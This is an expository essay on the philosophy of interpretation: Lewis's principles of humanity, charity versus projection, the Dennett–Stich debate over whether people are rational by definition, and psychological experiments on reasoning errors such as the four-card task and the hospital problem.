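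If we swap the two pairs of numbers, Karl prefers the horrible world and thinks it nine times as likely as the ordinary one. But the total probability and the contribution to the sum are both still 0.10. No evidence Karl could get, and nothing he could do, would rule out one of these worlds and leave the other. So every action keeps its value, and the perverse interpretation fits him exactly as well as the sensible one. Since this works for any two worlds that match in his evidence and behaviour, Lewis concludes that fit alone would leave people's attitudes radically underdetermined. The model leaves out a good deal, such as changes in basic values, but he doubts that including it would remove the problem.

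Lewis wrote in 1974 that a proof that there were two perfect solutions would only show that some constraint was missing. The constraints he added in 1983 are principles of humanity, and he cites his own earlier paper alongside Grandy's article. They favour attitudes we would think "reasonable for one who has lived the life that he has lived". If Karl has lived in deceptive conditions, they require us to attribute mistakes to him. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis again describes them as the second part of a theory of content, needed because fit alone settles too little.

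Elliott finds three kinds of presumption in Lewis's writings, one of which concerns basic desires. Tastes differ, but we couldn't make sense of someone who craved a saucer of mud for its own sake. It would be just as hard to understand why Karl likes a world that is horrible wherever he isn't looking.

Another concerns inductive biases, meaning how plausible a person finds various hypotheses before he has any evidence. We should presume that Karl expects unobserved things to be much like observed ones. This presumption counts against both the swapped probabilities and the method that leads from three mushrooms to a hollow moon.

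The remaining presumption concerns which contents are eligible, meaning suitable as objects of belief and desire at all. Philosophers use the word "grue" for things that are green if someone has examined them by a certain date, and blue if nobody has. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but we should presume that Karl expects the next one to be green rather than grue. Similarly, we should presume that he wants a long life, not that he wants a long life if he was born on any day but Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if he was born on a Monday. Lewis bases this presumption on a distinction between natural and unnatural properties. Things that share a natural property really resemble one another, while an unnatural property groups things more arbitrarily.

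Evidence can override all these presumptions. Lewis discusses "quaddition", an operation that matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 when either number is large enough. By default, someone doing his arithmetic homework intends to add, even if he has never met a sum that would distinguish the two operations. He could decide to quadd instead, but he would have to say or think something that made addition a poor fit.

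Elliott warns against equating these principles of humanity with the 1974 principle of charity. The earlier principle covered the step from evidence to belief, and fit now covers much of that step. In the mushroom case, humanity concerns how open-minded Karl is before he has seen any mushrooms, and fit concerns how much seeing three harmless ones should change his beliefs. Fit also matters more in the later theory, where humanity mainly breaks ties between interpretations that fit equally well. In 1974 the two constraints on Karl's attitudes looked more like independent demands, and an interpreter had to compromise between them.

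The later theory also uses more information. In 1974, charity covered only the evidence Karl had actually received, and rationalisation covered only what he actually did. Elliott objects that a man may be afraid of clowns because he would run if he saw one, even if he never does. An interpreter who considered only his actual evidence and behaviour would miss the fear.

Finally, Lewis came to think that Karl's attitudes depend on how his inner states work in people generally, not just in him. Karl might be in a state that in most people is the belief that one is a fool, even if an interpreter who studied only Karl would never ascribe that belief to him. Elliott reports that Lewis later called the 1974 paper "too behaviouristic" and explained that it had grown out of a conversation in which he conceded too much to Davidson.

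This helps with the question of whose pattern of attitudes humanity should use as its standard. Elliott takes the common values in the 1974 paper to be those of human beings, and thinks Lewis would have allowed Martians to have different ones. If so, a Martian who ascribed Martian desires to Karl would presumably misinterpret him, even if the interpretation seemed natural to the Martian.

The result is only partly precise. Lewis states fit as a formula, at least in the simplified model, but Elliott notes that Lewis gave little more than examples of the principles of humanity. The model also can't represent faulty inference, because the person in it always updates his probabilities perfectly. It can represent a sailor who makes too much of two stormy Fridays only as someone who already found unlucky days rather plausible. Lewis knew this was unrealistic and expected only "near-enough" rationality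 from real people, but he didn't give a version of the formula that allows for bad reasoning.

### Errors we would make and errors we should make

Lewis's improved principle of charity is ambiguous about bad reasoning. In 1974 he tells us to ascribe to Karl the errors that we think we "would have made, or should have made" with his evidence and training. These are usually the same errors, as with the stopped watch, but they differ when people predictably reason worse than they ought to.

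Suppose people ought to follow the mushroom rule, but many go only by the share of harmless mushrooms they have met so far. Suppose also that poisoning is worse, at −9 instead of −3.

| Rule | Our estimate (10 harmless in 100) | Karl's estimate (3 in 3) | Value to Karl of eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: (harmless + 1)/(all + 2) | 0.11 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Hasty: harmless/all | 0.10 | 1 | +1 |

With a hundred cases, the two rules give almost the same answer, so we could have used either to reach our belief that about one mushroom in ten is safe. Lewis's condition requires only that some shared method lead approximately to our beliefs and to Karl's. It therefore allows us to ascribe to Karl either a confidence of 0.8 or complete certainty.

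Suppose Karl eats the mushroom. Normative interpretation ascribes the attitudes someone ought to have. If we ascribe the belief Karl ought to have, we must conclude that he minds poisoning at most four times as much as he enjoys a meal, since otherwise 0.8 − 0.2x would be negative. That makes him reckless. Projective interpretation ascribes the attitudes the interpreter would have in his place. If we remember that we stopped worrying altogether after three good meals of our own, we conclude that he minds poisoning as much as anyone and has jumped to a conclusion. The choice between the two methods thus changes what we think he wants.

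Seeing more of Karl's behaviour might show whether he is reckless or hasty. A reckless Karl, who sees a one-in-five chance of poisoning, would still pay something for an antidote if he minds being poisoned at all, while a hasty Karl, who is certain he won't be poisoned, would pay nothing. But if we have only seen him eat, our verdict depends on which half of Lewis's phrase we follow.

Lewis mostly writes about what people "should" think. He introduces charity as a principle about what Karl ought to believe, and in 1983 he speaks of reasonable attitudes. Siantonas finds the later Lewis more objective still, appealing less to the interpreter's own opinions. But Lewis also mentions that training may or may not cure hasty generalisation, and Elliott points out that he warned against interpreting people as too rational. Lewis seems to have wanted interpreters to allow for common failings, but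 not to have decided how much those failings should count. Grandy's principle, at least as Gibson reads it, is more clearly about what people "would" think.

### Should an interpreter look for rationality or knowledge?

In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, the philosopher Robert Williams (2021) takes the "should" side outright. He first explains the contents of perceptions and of intentions to move by their biological function, much as a thermostat's metal strip represents the temperature because of its function in the device. He then takes for granted certain facts about which evidence justifies which beliefs, and which beliefs and desires justify which actions. On his account, the correct interpretation of someone's beliefs and desires is the one that "makes the agent most rational".

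Williams means substantive rationality, which concerns what people believe and want as well as whether their attitudes are consistent. Siantonas explains why with the example of Lucy, who has looked at a house in York and gone home to Leeds. On a perverse interpretation, she thinks that nothing now exists beyond what she can see or affect, but that there will be a house in York when she goes back on Tuesday. These beliefs are consistent, and they even explain why she signs the contract, since she expects to sleep there on Tuesday night. To rule this interpretation out, Williams has to say that it is irrational for Lucy to think York has vanished, and also irrational for her to have no opinion about it, since otherwise we could interpret her as undecided.

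In ordinary cases this gives much the same results as Lewis's principles of humanity. But an interpreter who looks for the most rational reading can misinterpret people who don't pay attention. Siantonas describes a case in which Suzy goes to a party and sees a red beanbag and a blue one. Her usually honest host tells her, falsely, that a trick bulb would make anything under it look red, and that the bag that looks blue is really the red one. She listens politely and thinks no more about it. The next day she mentions "that one, which was red and in the middle".

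Suzy is surely talking about the bag that looked red to her. But given what the host told her, she ought to believe that the bag that looked blue was red, so if we pick the reading that makes her belief most rational, she is talking about the blue bag. Siantonas thinks that Williams can get the right reading by fixing in advance that Suzy ignored her host and relied on her eyes. Given that lapse, it is more rational for her to believe that the red bag was red. This seems right, but the interpretation now depends largely on the origin of her belief, as it did in Grandy's account of Paul at the party. An interpreter following the principle of humanity expects guests to ignore such remarks, and can start from the reading that she means the red bag.

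Timothy Williamson, whom Siantonas also discusses, proposes that the correct interpretation is the one that ascribes the most knowledge. This handles Paul's case, because Paul has no way of knowing anything about the philosopher in the garden but can know a good deal about the man in front of him. Williamson therefore avoids the problem with counting true beliefs, and he doesn't have to say which causal connections matter, except that they are the ones that give us knowledge.

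The proposal does less well when someone makes a sensible generalisation that turns out to be false. Siantonas imagines Beatrice, a European who says that all swans are white before reports of black swans arrive from Australia. If her word "swan" covers only European swans, what she says is true and she probably knows it. If it covers all swans, she is wrong. An interpreter who attributes as much knowledge to Beatrice as possible should therefore choose the European meaning. When the reports arrive, Beatrice says that some swans are black, and the interpreter has to switch to the wider meaning. This makes it look as though the meaning of her word has changed, although she has only changed her mind about swans.

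One could try to avoid the switch by counting all the knowledge she acquires in her lifetime. The later reports would then outweigh her early generalisation, and "swan" would have the wider meaning throughout. But suppose Beatrice has a double who lives exactly the same life until dying of a sudden illness just before the ships return. The double never learns about the black swans, so the European meaning still maximises her knowledge. The two women would have meant different things by "swan" even while they were alike in every respect, merely because one was going to fall ill. On the principle of humanity, both mean what we mean, and they make the mistake we would have made after seeing only white swans.

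Siantonas's own remedy is to choose the interpretation on which a person's habits of thought are best suited to gaining knowledge in normal conditions. This handles both women well, because each was ready to change her mind about swans, whether or not she got the chance. It is less clear how the remedy applies to a habit that seldom leads to knowledge, such as seeing a pattern in two stormy Fridays. An interpreter who wants to attribute the best available habits to the sailor has reason to look for another reading, even if nearly everyone in his position would have become superstitious.

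## Does the principle leave it open whether people are rational?

An interpreter who looks for the most rational reading of everyone she meets will find less irrationality than one who expects ordinary mistakes. On a view that Daniel Dennett developed in the 1970s, the first interpreter seems unable to find any. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) starts with a chess computer so complicated that not even its designers can predict its moves by tracing its circuits or program. An opponent can still predict them by working out the best move open to it, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expecting it to make that move. Dennett calls anything whose behaviour people can predict in this way an intentional system. The prediction doesn't depend on whether the machine "really" has beliefs.

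People and animals are intentional systems. If a mouse can see a cat to its left and cheese to its right, we expect it to go right. We suppose it believes that there is a cat on the left and that it had better not go left if there is a cat there, and that it draws the conclusion. If it might fail to draw that conclusion, it might walk up to the cat, and we could not predict what it will do from the beliefs we ascribed. Dennett concludes that to treat something as an intentional system is to assume that it is rational.

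From this idea the American philosopher Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reconstructs an argument that no experiment could show people to be systematically irrational:

1. To ascribe beliefs and desires to someone is to treat him as an intentional system.
2. An intentional system believes and wants what it ought to, given its senses, needs and history, and acts as it would be rational to act with those beliefs and desires.
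3. So nobody can coherently ascribe beliefs to something that reasons irrationally.
4. To infer is to form new beliefs from old ones or from experience.
5. So whatever infers at all infers rationally.
6. An experiment could show people to be systematically irrational only by showing that they infer, and that they do it irrationally.
7. So no experiment could show this.

The argument doesn't prove that people are rational. As Stich points out, people might behave so erratically that it would be useless to ascribe beliefs to them. An experiment could show this, but it wouldn't show bad reasoning, because on this view there would be no reasoning to criticise.

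Dennett's statements were more qualified, and Stich claims only that Dennett "flirted" with the argument. In 1971 Dennett already accepted that every actual system is imperfect. If a creature followed a rule of logic on some subjects and ignored it on others, we could replace the general rule we ascribe to it with a narrower rule for each subject. But he thought that every such repair would make prediction more cumbersome, and that we would eventually give up assuming rationality and predict the creature's behaviour from its design, as an engineer does with a machine.

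### What the experiments found

Stich cites three lines of research against the argument. In the first, the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four cards, each with one half masked. They asked which masks people would need to remove to find out whether the cards followed this rule: if there is a circle on the left, there is a circle on the right. Card (a) showed a circle on the left, card (b) a left half with no circle, card (c) a circle on the right, and card (d) a right half with no circle.

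The answer is (a) and (d). The rule is false if the hidden half of (a) has no circle or the hidden half of (d) has one, and nothing under the other two masks could make it false. Only five of the 128 university students in one group, about 4%, gave this answer. The most common mistakes were to choose (a) and (c), or (a) alone. Some of the people who had chosen only (a) then removed the masks from both (a) and (d) and found a circle under each. Many of them agreed that (d) made the rule false but still insisted that they had needed to see only (a).

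A defender of charity might say the students understood the question differently. Taking "if" to mean "if and only if" wouldn't make their answers right, because they would then have needed to see all four cards. They might instead have thought they were supposed to pick cards that could confirm the rule, which would make (a) and (c) a sensible choice. But this does little to explain the people who saw (d) refute the rule and still denied that they had needed to see it.

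People did far better with a more familiar kind of rule. When the cards were envelopes and the rule was that a sealed envelope has a fivepenny stamp on it, 22 out of 24 people chose correctly, though the logic was the same. So people may be rather like Dennett's imagined creature, whose use of a logical rule depends on the subject matter.

The second line of research concerns probability. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people personality profiles and asked how likely it was that the person described belonged to various groups. If a profile made someone seem unlikely to be a lawyer but likely to be a Republican, people judged him moderately likely to be a Republican lawyer. They rated this as significantly more likely than his being a lawyer, which is impossible, since every Republican lawyer is a lawyer. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge how well the profile matches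 each stereotype and then average the results. If the match gives 0.1 for lawyer and 0.7 for Republican, averaging gives 0.4, but the probability that he is both can't be higher than 0.1.

One group of subjects judged the simple categories and another judged the combinations, so the experiment didn't show any individual openly contradicting themselves. It is evidence of a faulty way of forming judgements, which someone could use for years without noticing that their judgements conflict.

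In the third line of research, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and their colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. During the task, the experimenters told them they were doing much better than average, about average or much worse, but this feedback had been fixed in advance. Afterwards the experimenters told everyone so, and even showed them the instruction sheet that had assigned them to success or failure. Yet people who had received good reports still rated their ability at the task well above the average group's ratings, and people who had received bad reports still rated theirs below.

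The success with the envelopes is the least secure of these results. In a footnote, Stich refers readers to work by Richard Griggs and J. R. Cox on the "elusive" effect of realistic material. But in *Philosophy of Psychology*, Mason, Sripada and Stich describe a large experimental literature on reasoning from the last three decades of the twentieth century, and call many of its findings troubling. The dispute with Dennett doesn't depend on exact figures. The argument above would rule out all such findings in advance, so Stich needs only one finding that a psychologist could coherently report.

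### Errors we can imagine making

Stich rejects the first premise because he thinks ordinary talk about beliefs doesn't treat people as ideally rational. The students who defended (a) and (c) plainly believed those were the cards to look at, and saying so isn't puzzling. Dennett could point out that when someone seems to contradict himself outright, we suspect we have misunderstood him, as Quine advised translators to do. If belief required rationality, that would explain our suspicion.

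Stich has another explanation. He thinks that when we describe people in terms of beliefs and desires, we presuppose that they are like us in the relevant ways. We are comfortable ascribing a mistake that we can imagine making, such as choosing the wrong cards. We become doubtful only when we can't imagine making the mistake ourselves, as is usually the case with a blatant contradiction.

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, reprinted from 1981, illustrates the difference with two factory workers. Oscar is an engineer whose job is to stop operations that could cause an explosion. One day he lets an operation go ahead and there is an explosion. His data entailed an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger, but nobody could have known this until six months later, when a mathematician proved the theorem needed to derive it. Otto has a humbler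 job, and has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. He says that he saw it, remembered the instruction and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order an evacuation.

Each man failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what he believed, and an ideally rational agent would have drawn both conclusions. Yet we accept Oscar's explanation at once, while we suspect that Otto was asleep or had some sinister motive. Stich can explain the difference, because we can easily imagine missing what Oscar missed, but not what Otto says he missed.

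Stich's account is close to Grandy's principle, since both measure other people against ourselves. He also thinks it is a mistake to group Davidson with Dennett, because Davidson never used the notion of an ideally rational system and held that anyone he could interpret must have a pattern of beliefs much like his own. If Stich is right, the objection that charity makes people rational by definition applies more clearly to the early Dennett than to Davidson, though Davidson went on to argue that most of those beliefs must be true.

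### What does the lemonade seller believe?

Stich also gives a more everyday example, of a neighbourhood boy who gives him the wrong change at a lemonade stand. A glass costs 12 cents, Stich hands over a quarter, and the boy gives him back 11 cents instead of 13. Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet very good at doing sums in his head, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat.

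It is harder to say exactly what the boy believes. He presumably believes that a quarter is worth 25 cents, that the lemonade costs 12, that he has handed back 11, and that this is the right change. An ideal reasoner with the first three beliefs would also believe that he owed 13 cents and had given too little, which contradicts the fourth. Saying that the boy made a mistake leaves several possibilities open. He may believe that 25 − 12 = 11. He may have done the sum correctly but miscounted the coins, in which case he doesn't believe that he has handed back 11. Or he may know that 25 − 12 = 13 but have failed to use that knowledge.

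Dennett discussed the case in his reply to Stich, *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). He thought the ordinary description seems clear only until someone asks exactly what the boy believes. We can treat the boy as roughly rational, or as rational by a standard that allows for his limited abilities, but there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs he had as he handed over the coins.

Often, though, a few questions would settle the matter. If the boy answers "eleven" when Stich asks him what 25 minus 12 is, he has a false belief about arithmetic. If he says "thirteen", looks at the coins and adds two pennies, he knew the sum and didn't apply it. Even before asking, an interpreter can guess that the boy is more likely to have made a mistake in subtracting than to be wrong about what a quarter is worth, because children more often make mistakes in subtraction. Dennett may still be right about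 some cases. Perhaps the boy gave the change so quickly that he had no definite belief about the sum. Then there is no fact about what he believed the sum to be, but he still gave the wrong change by mistake.

Stich distinguishes a hard and a soft line in Dennett's work. The hard line keeps the ideal of perfect rationality, and talk of beliefs no longer applies where people fall short of it. On the soft line, people are imperfect intentional systems with particular weaknesses of memory or reasoning. Dennett had earlier been wary of the soft line. He compared setting a permissible level of error to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with no more than *k* illegal moves would count as legal.

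Stich prefers the soft line but thinks it still gives ideal rationality too large a role. The soft line describes people by how they depart from an ideal system, while Stich thinks we compare them with ourselves. The comparison with chess also seems to assume something Stich denies, that rules of perfect rationality define belief in the way that the rules of chess define the game.

This leaves Dennett's worry that we can't predict anything from the mouse's beliefs if it might not draw the obvious conclusion. The philosophers Fodor and Lepore reply, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, that prediction doesn't require perfect reasoning. Ascribing beliefs would still have some predictive value even if creatures drew such conclusions only 87% of the time.

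We can also predict mistakes. Some chess players reliably fall for a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. An opponent who has noticed this can exploit it without knowing what is wrong with the way the player plans his moves. Dennett knew that people make such predictions, but he regarded them as loose generalisations that a rigorous science would restate in terms of the player's design. Fodor and Lepore think that any reliable connection between someone's mental states and his behaviour supports a prediction, whether or not the connection is rational.

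This answers the claim that every prediction assumes perfect rationality. It doesn't show how interpretation could begin without any assumptions, because an opponent who says that the player overlooked the fork has already assumed that he wanted to keep both pieces. Fodor and Lepore anticipate the reply that such predictions work only against a background of rationality, and they ask for an argument. The problem of the two unknowns provides part of one. If every combination of errors were equally likely, the player's moves would fit too many combinations of beliefs and aims. But an interpreter can deal with that by expecting some errors more than others, without assuming that the player makes none.

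### Did evolution make people rational?

Dennett also appealed to natural selection. He thought that if we found strange creatures on another planet and knew they had evolved, we could expect them to respond appropriately to their surroundings, and so could start ascribing beliefs and desires to them. One might similarly argue that evolution must have given humans generally true beliefs and sound methods of reasoning.

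Stich answers with an experiment on rats. John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour, then exposed them to enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode, the rats strongly avoided the flavour. Other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The food in the laboratory was harmless, and Stich suspects that most illnesses among wild rats also have nothing to do with distinctively flavoured food, though he knows of no studies of this.

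If he is right, a rat that "believes" such food to be poisonous is usually wrong, but natural selection could still favour the habit. Suppose only one in twenty of the foods rats avoid this way is poisonous, and eating it again would be fatal. A rat that avoids all twenty is wrong nineteen times and survives. Selection favours habits that help animals reproduce, which may not be the ones that yield the most true beliefs.

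Fodor and Lepore object instead that even if evolution did give people mostly true beliefs, this would be a fact about the history of the species. Biologists would have to establish it with evidence, and contrary fossil evidence would count against it. It couldn't show that beliefs must be mostly true by definition.

### Is what I would think just what I should think?

In *Mid-Term Examination* (1987), which Fodor and Lepore quote, Dennett treats normative and projective interpretation as rivals. In normative interpretation we consider what someone ought to think, and in projective interpretation we consider what we would think in his place. Dennett counted himself a defender of normative principles. Stich's account is projective, and so is the principle of humanity if it concerns what people *would* think.

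But a defender of normative principles might doubt that these are two different methods. Suppose Anna wants to know what she would think if someone showed her the four cards. She works through the problem and tries to get it right. If she decides on (a) and (d), she reports that she would choose them. She can't report (a) and (c) if she sees that this answer is wrong, because then it is no longer her answer. So when she asks what she would think, she seems to find out only what she thinks she *should* think.

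Even if this were the only way to answer the question, the two principles could still give different results. Anna may be one of the many people who get the problem wrong. She decides on (a) and (c) and expects other people to choose the same. She mistakenly believes that everyone should think this, but she will predict the students in the experiment much better than someone who applies the correct rules of logic and expects them all to choose (a) and (d).

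Anna can also use what she knows about herself. If she remembers choosing (a) and (c) before a friend explained the problem, she can say that she would have chosen those cards and would have been wrong. Fodor and Lepore's example of the Moon is similar. Everyone knows the Moon looks larger near the horizon, and Anna can predict that it will look larger to her this evening, though she knows it won't have grown. Stich makes the general point that when we imagine ourselves in another person's place, we know we are far from perfectly rational.

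So the two principles remain distinct, but the argument reveals a weakness in projection. If Anna had always found such problems easy, working through this one repeatedly would not teach her how other people go wrong, and she would need evidence about them.

Stich adds that it is often unclear what someone ought to believe. Should Descartes have believed his own theory of vortices? When an insect flies past a frog, should the frog believe that there is an insect there, or only that there is food? Stich doubts that any general theory could answer all such questions. The question "What would I have believed with Descartes's evidence and training?" is also hard to answer, but at least its meaning is clear.

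The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in the opposite direction, from what people would think to what they should think. As Stich explains, Cohen held that our only evidence about good reasoning comes from people's intuitions about particular inferences. A theory of how people *ought* to reason and a psychological theory of their underlying competence in reasoning both systematise these intuitions in the same way, so the two theories must agree, and normal people's competence can't be at fault. Cohen accepted that people often make mistakes through inattention or poor memory, much as speakers who know their grammar sometimes produce ungrammatical sentences. He thought an experiment could reveal such mistakes, but not a defect in the competence itself.

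Stich objects that people may differ in their competence at reasoning, as they do in their grammar. Cohen would then have to say either that everyone is right by their own standard or that the majority is right. Stich finds both answers implausible. Most people probably ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, so he concludes that most people reason badly about it.

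In his view, we should judge an inference by the principles that experts in that kind of reasoning accept after reflection. A psychologist can then find that ordinary people reason badly about probability, just as they might about physics. One can still ask whether the experts might all be wrong. But on this proposal, as on the ordinary view, people's settled habits of thought don't count as correct just because they are widespread.

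### Do people err as we do by definition?

Stich complained that Dennett's view would make the scientific study of irrationality incoherent. The same complaint may apply to Stich's own view and to the principle of humanity. If only things that resemble us can have beliefs, then nobody with beliefs could turn out to err in a way wholly unlike ours. We would have replaced one truth by definition, that people are rational, with another, that people err as we do, and no experiment could refute either.

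To see how serious this is, imagine a second lemonade seller who always gives the right change, except that when he owes 13 cents he gives 11. He does this whatever the lemonade costs and whichever coins he receives. He has no trouble counting thirteen pebbles. Every evening he finds a few cents too many in his box and goes through his sales to find out why. Children make plenty of mistakes in subtraction, but presumably not this one.

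On a strict version of the principle of humanity, an interpreter can never ascribe an error like this. She must find a more familiar explanation, perhaps that the boy is dishonest and only pretends to be puzzled. If no familiar explanation fits, she must say that he has no definite beliefs about the change he gives. On a defeasible version, she also starts by suspecting dishonesty, because it is much more common than a blind spot for a single number, but she can test the suspicion. She might promise the boy a dollar for every customer to whom he gives the correct change. If he misses out on the dollar whenever he owes 13 cents, and is as baffled as anyone, she can conclude that he really makes this strange mistake. Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett similarly defend a presumption that people are rational, which evidence can overturn.

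The strict version is hard to state clearly. Stich says that errors we can't imagine making undermine talk of beliefs, but anyone who has followed the story of the second boy has in some sense imagined his error. If that is enough, the strict version excludes almost nothing. If instead we have to imagine how it could seem *natural* to give 11 cents for 13, then what counts as a possible error depends on how imaginative the interpreter is.

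Fodor and Lepore raise a related difficulty for projective accounts of what it means to ascribe a belief. Roughly, on such an account, to say that Smith believes something is to say that he is in a state that would normally make *me* say it. Smith's three-year-old hears him talking about the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, and thinks that his father has beliefs about it that he himself couldn't express. That seems true. But on the projective account, the child's thought contradicts itself, since no state would make the child say such things. What Smith can believe surely doesn't depend on what his child can say, and the second boy's mistakes don't seem to depend on which mistakes his customers can imagine making.

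Fodor and Lepore also doubt that anyone gains much by making such claims true by definition. They imagine Dennett insisting that nothing counts as a belief unless it belongs to a mostly true or mostly rational set. Somebody who failed this test would have no beliefs, but he might have "shmeliefs", which would represent the same things and affect his behaviour in the same way but fall outside the definition. The reply works just as well against strict humanity. If the second boy has no beliefs about the change he gives, he has shmeliefs about it, which guide what he hands over and leave him puzzled in the evening. A psychologist who studied him would discover the same thing whichever word she used.

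Stich thinks that ascribing a belief involves a claim of similarity, and similarity comes in degrees, so his position is less strict than the phrase "errors we can't imagine" suggests. The further someone's pattern of inference departs from ours, the more reluctant we are to ascribe particular beliefs to him. On this view, the second boy could have ordinary beliefs about lemonade and quarters, and only his beliefs about 13 cents would be hard to state.

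Even the strict version rules out much less than a principle that makes people rational by definition. If "we" are human beings in general, then "people err as we do" implies almost nothing about how well people reason. They could all be hopeless at it, as long as they went wrong in similar ways. The principle is therefore compatible with an experiment in which 123 out of 128 students make a mistake. The strict version causes trouble mainly when we interpret Martians or unusual individuals such as the second boy.

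David Lewis's later theory requires some rationality and adds presumptions that evidence can defeat. He thought that the concept of belief comes from folk psychology, the assumptions that people tacitly use to explain and predict one another. Lewis held that ordinary people know that nobody is perfectly rational, and in a passage that Elliott quotes, he writes that folk psychology "credits us with a modicum of rationality in our acting, believing, and desiring". If folk psychology assumed perfect rationality, it would be false of everyone, and perhaps nobody would have beliefs.

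In a 1993 letter, Lewis says that such a theory first distinguishes more rational from less rational conduct, and then predicts a certain amount of the more rational kind. This easily allows for students who choose the wrong cards. It also lets Lewis keep the mathematics of probability and expected value as an account of standards we would *like* to meet, while accepting that people take shortcuts because their memory and powers of calculation are limited.

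However, Lewis treats some rationality as part of what it is to have beliefs, a view Elliott calls a weak kind of constitutive rationality. On this view, folk psychology must be at least nearly true of us if we have beliefs at all. So most people must mostly meet its modest standards most of the time, and we don't need an experiment to establish this. But evidence about a particular person can override Lewis's principles of humanity.

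| View | An experiment could show that | An experiment could not show that |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality by definition | it is useless to ascribe beliefs to people | people have beliefs and reason irrationally in systematic ways |
| Strict humanity | nearly everyone makes some familiar mistake | someone makes a mistake that we can't imagine making |
| Defeasible humanity with Lewis's modicum | nearly everyone makes a familiar mistake, or someone makes a very strange one | people have beliefs, but most of them rarely make even rough sense |

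The last exclusion hardly limits what psychologists can find, because their experiments already depend on a good deal of sensible behaviour. Wason and Johnson-Laird could report a mistake only if the students had understood the instructions, could see the cards and were trying to answer. If the students had been just as likely to be naming their favourite shapes, their choices would have been no evidence about their logic. But this shows only that each experiment requires a minimum of rationality. Psychologists can take different things for granted in different experiments, so they might still find that people reason far worse than anyone had supposed on one subject after another. Lewis doesn't say how much rationality a modicum is, so his view leaves unclear when psychologists should stop speaking of bad reasoning and start to doubt that their subjects have beliefs.

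## How does an interpreter know which errors to expect?

The principle of humanity doesn't tell an interpreter how to find out which mistakes someone in the subject's situation would make. She can imagine herself in his place, as Anna did with the four cards, rely on what everyone knows about people, or look up what psychologists have found. These methods usually agree, but when they don't, the beliefs she ascribes to him can depend on which one she uses.

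Suppose a town has two maternity hospitals. One delivers 45 babies a day and the other delivers 15, and half of all newborns are boys. Omar will win £100 if more than 60% of tomorrow's babies at the hospital he picks are boys. He picks the larger one. This is the worse bet, because small groups tend to differ more from the average than large ones do. Boys make up more than 60% of the births on about 15% of days at the smaller hospital, but on only about 7% of days at the larger.

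To work out what Omar believes about the hospitals, Ines, a statistician, imagines making the choice herself. She would pick the larger hospital only if she knew something special about it, so she concludes that Omar thinks it delivers more boys than girls for some reason. Her neighbour relies on the common-sense assumption that people usually take whichever bet they think is more likely to win. He concludes that Omar thinks a lopsided day is more likely at the larger hospital, perhaps because more babies seem to offer more chances of one.

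A psychologist would give a third answer. *Rationality and Charity* (Thagard and Nisbett, 1983) cites research in which Kahneman and Tversky asked people about hospitals like these. The respondents thought an unusual proportion of boys was no more likely with 15 births a day than with 45. The psychologist would therefore conclude that Omar thinks the chances are equal and picked the larger hospital for no particular reason.

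We could test this by offering Omar £1 to switch. If he thinks the chances are equal, he should take the pound. If he thinks the larger hospital's chance is more than one percentage point higher, he should refuse, and we could then ask him why.

### Imagining oneself in the subject's place

Philosophers call Ines's method simulation. The main rival account of everyday interpretation is that people use a tacit theory of how minds work. Jackman argues that both accounts are compatible with the principle of charity in Wilson's form, which concerns only what words mean. If charity is instead a rule about rationality, it competes with simulation, because both are ways to decide which attitudes to ascribe. In Ines's case they happen to lead to the same answer, since she reasons well about chance.

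Her brother, who never studied statistics, might find the two bets equally good when he imagines choosing between them. He would then think Omar has the same belief that the psychologist attributes to him, without noticing that the belief is mistaken. So simulation sometimes works better for an interpreter who knows less. Ines could correct for this, as Anna could, by remembering her own past mistakes.

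The interpreter may also be wrong about what would motivate her. Davidson held that people are generally right about the mental causes of their emotions and actions, because interpreters have to read them that way. Thagard and Nisbett reply that researchers can investigate those causes and then ask people about them. People often name factors that had no influence and deny the influence of factors that did. An interpreter who imagines herself in someone's place might therefore predict his action correctly but give the wrong reason for it.

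### Why did Lewis stop at common sense?

Lewis drew his constraints on interpreting Karl from common sense alone. That restriction makes sense if, as he thought, folk psychology defines belief. People knew what beliefs were long before anyone did experiments about hospitals, so their results can hardly be part of what "belief" means. Jackman complains that Lewis does little to show that charity is part of the definition either.

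But even if common sense defines belief, an interpreter can use other information to find out what someone believes. Fingerprints aren't part of the ordinary concept of theft, but detectives still use them to catch thieves. Kahneman and Tversky's results can likewise be evidence about what Omar believes without being part of the concept of belief.

Gibson quotes Jennifer Hornsby, who says that we shouldn't assume at the outset that specialists could correct our everyday understanding of one another, as physicists correct everyday ideas about motion. Gibson follows the philosopher Georges Rey in taking her to mean that scientific methods have nothing to contribute to everyday interpretation. Her sentence doesn't go that far, and the stronger claim is hard to believe. If Omar takes the pound, an experiment has helped the psychologist understand him better than the neighbour does.

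### What psychology adds

Thagard and Nisbett ask how reluctant an interpreter should be to call someone irrational. The weakest rule they consider is not to assume irrationality in advance, and the strongest is never to conclude it. They choose a rule in between, under which she may judge people irrational only if she has "an empirically justified account of what they are doing" when they go wrong. They reject a stricter version that would require overwhelming evidence.

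The psychologist has to explain how Omar came to make his bad bet, not just point out that it was bad. Perhaps he considered only that each baby is as likely to be a boy at one hospital as at the other, and ignored the number of babies. That would make his belief an explicable error.

Another of their examples shows how charity can mislead an interpreter. People who learned that a student had a very good sense of humour predicted that his grades would be extremely high, just as they did for a student with very high intelligence scores, even though they regarded humour as weak evidence of grades. A charitable interpreter might wrongly conclude that they thought humour and grades were closely connected, since the prediction would then make sense.

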